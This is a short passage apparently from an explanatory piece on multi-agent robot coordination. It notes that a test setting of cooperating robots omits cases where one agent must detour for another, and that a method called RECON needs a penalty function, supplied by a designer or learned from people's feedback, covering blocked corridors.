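The setting also favoured any method that holds other agents fixed. The robots cooperate, and each one's movements depend only on its own actions, so the tests include no case like the clerk on the stairs, where one agent has to take a detour because of another.

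The central program also needs the penalty function, which the designer can supply or the program can learn from people's feedback. RECON can work out which robot should keep its shelf out of the corridor, but only once the penalty function covers blocked corridors.
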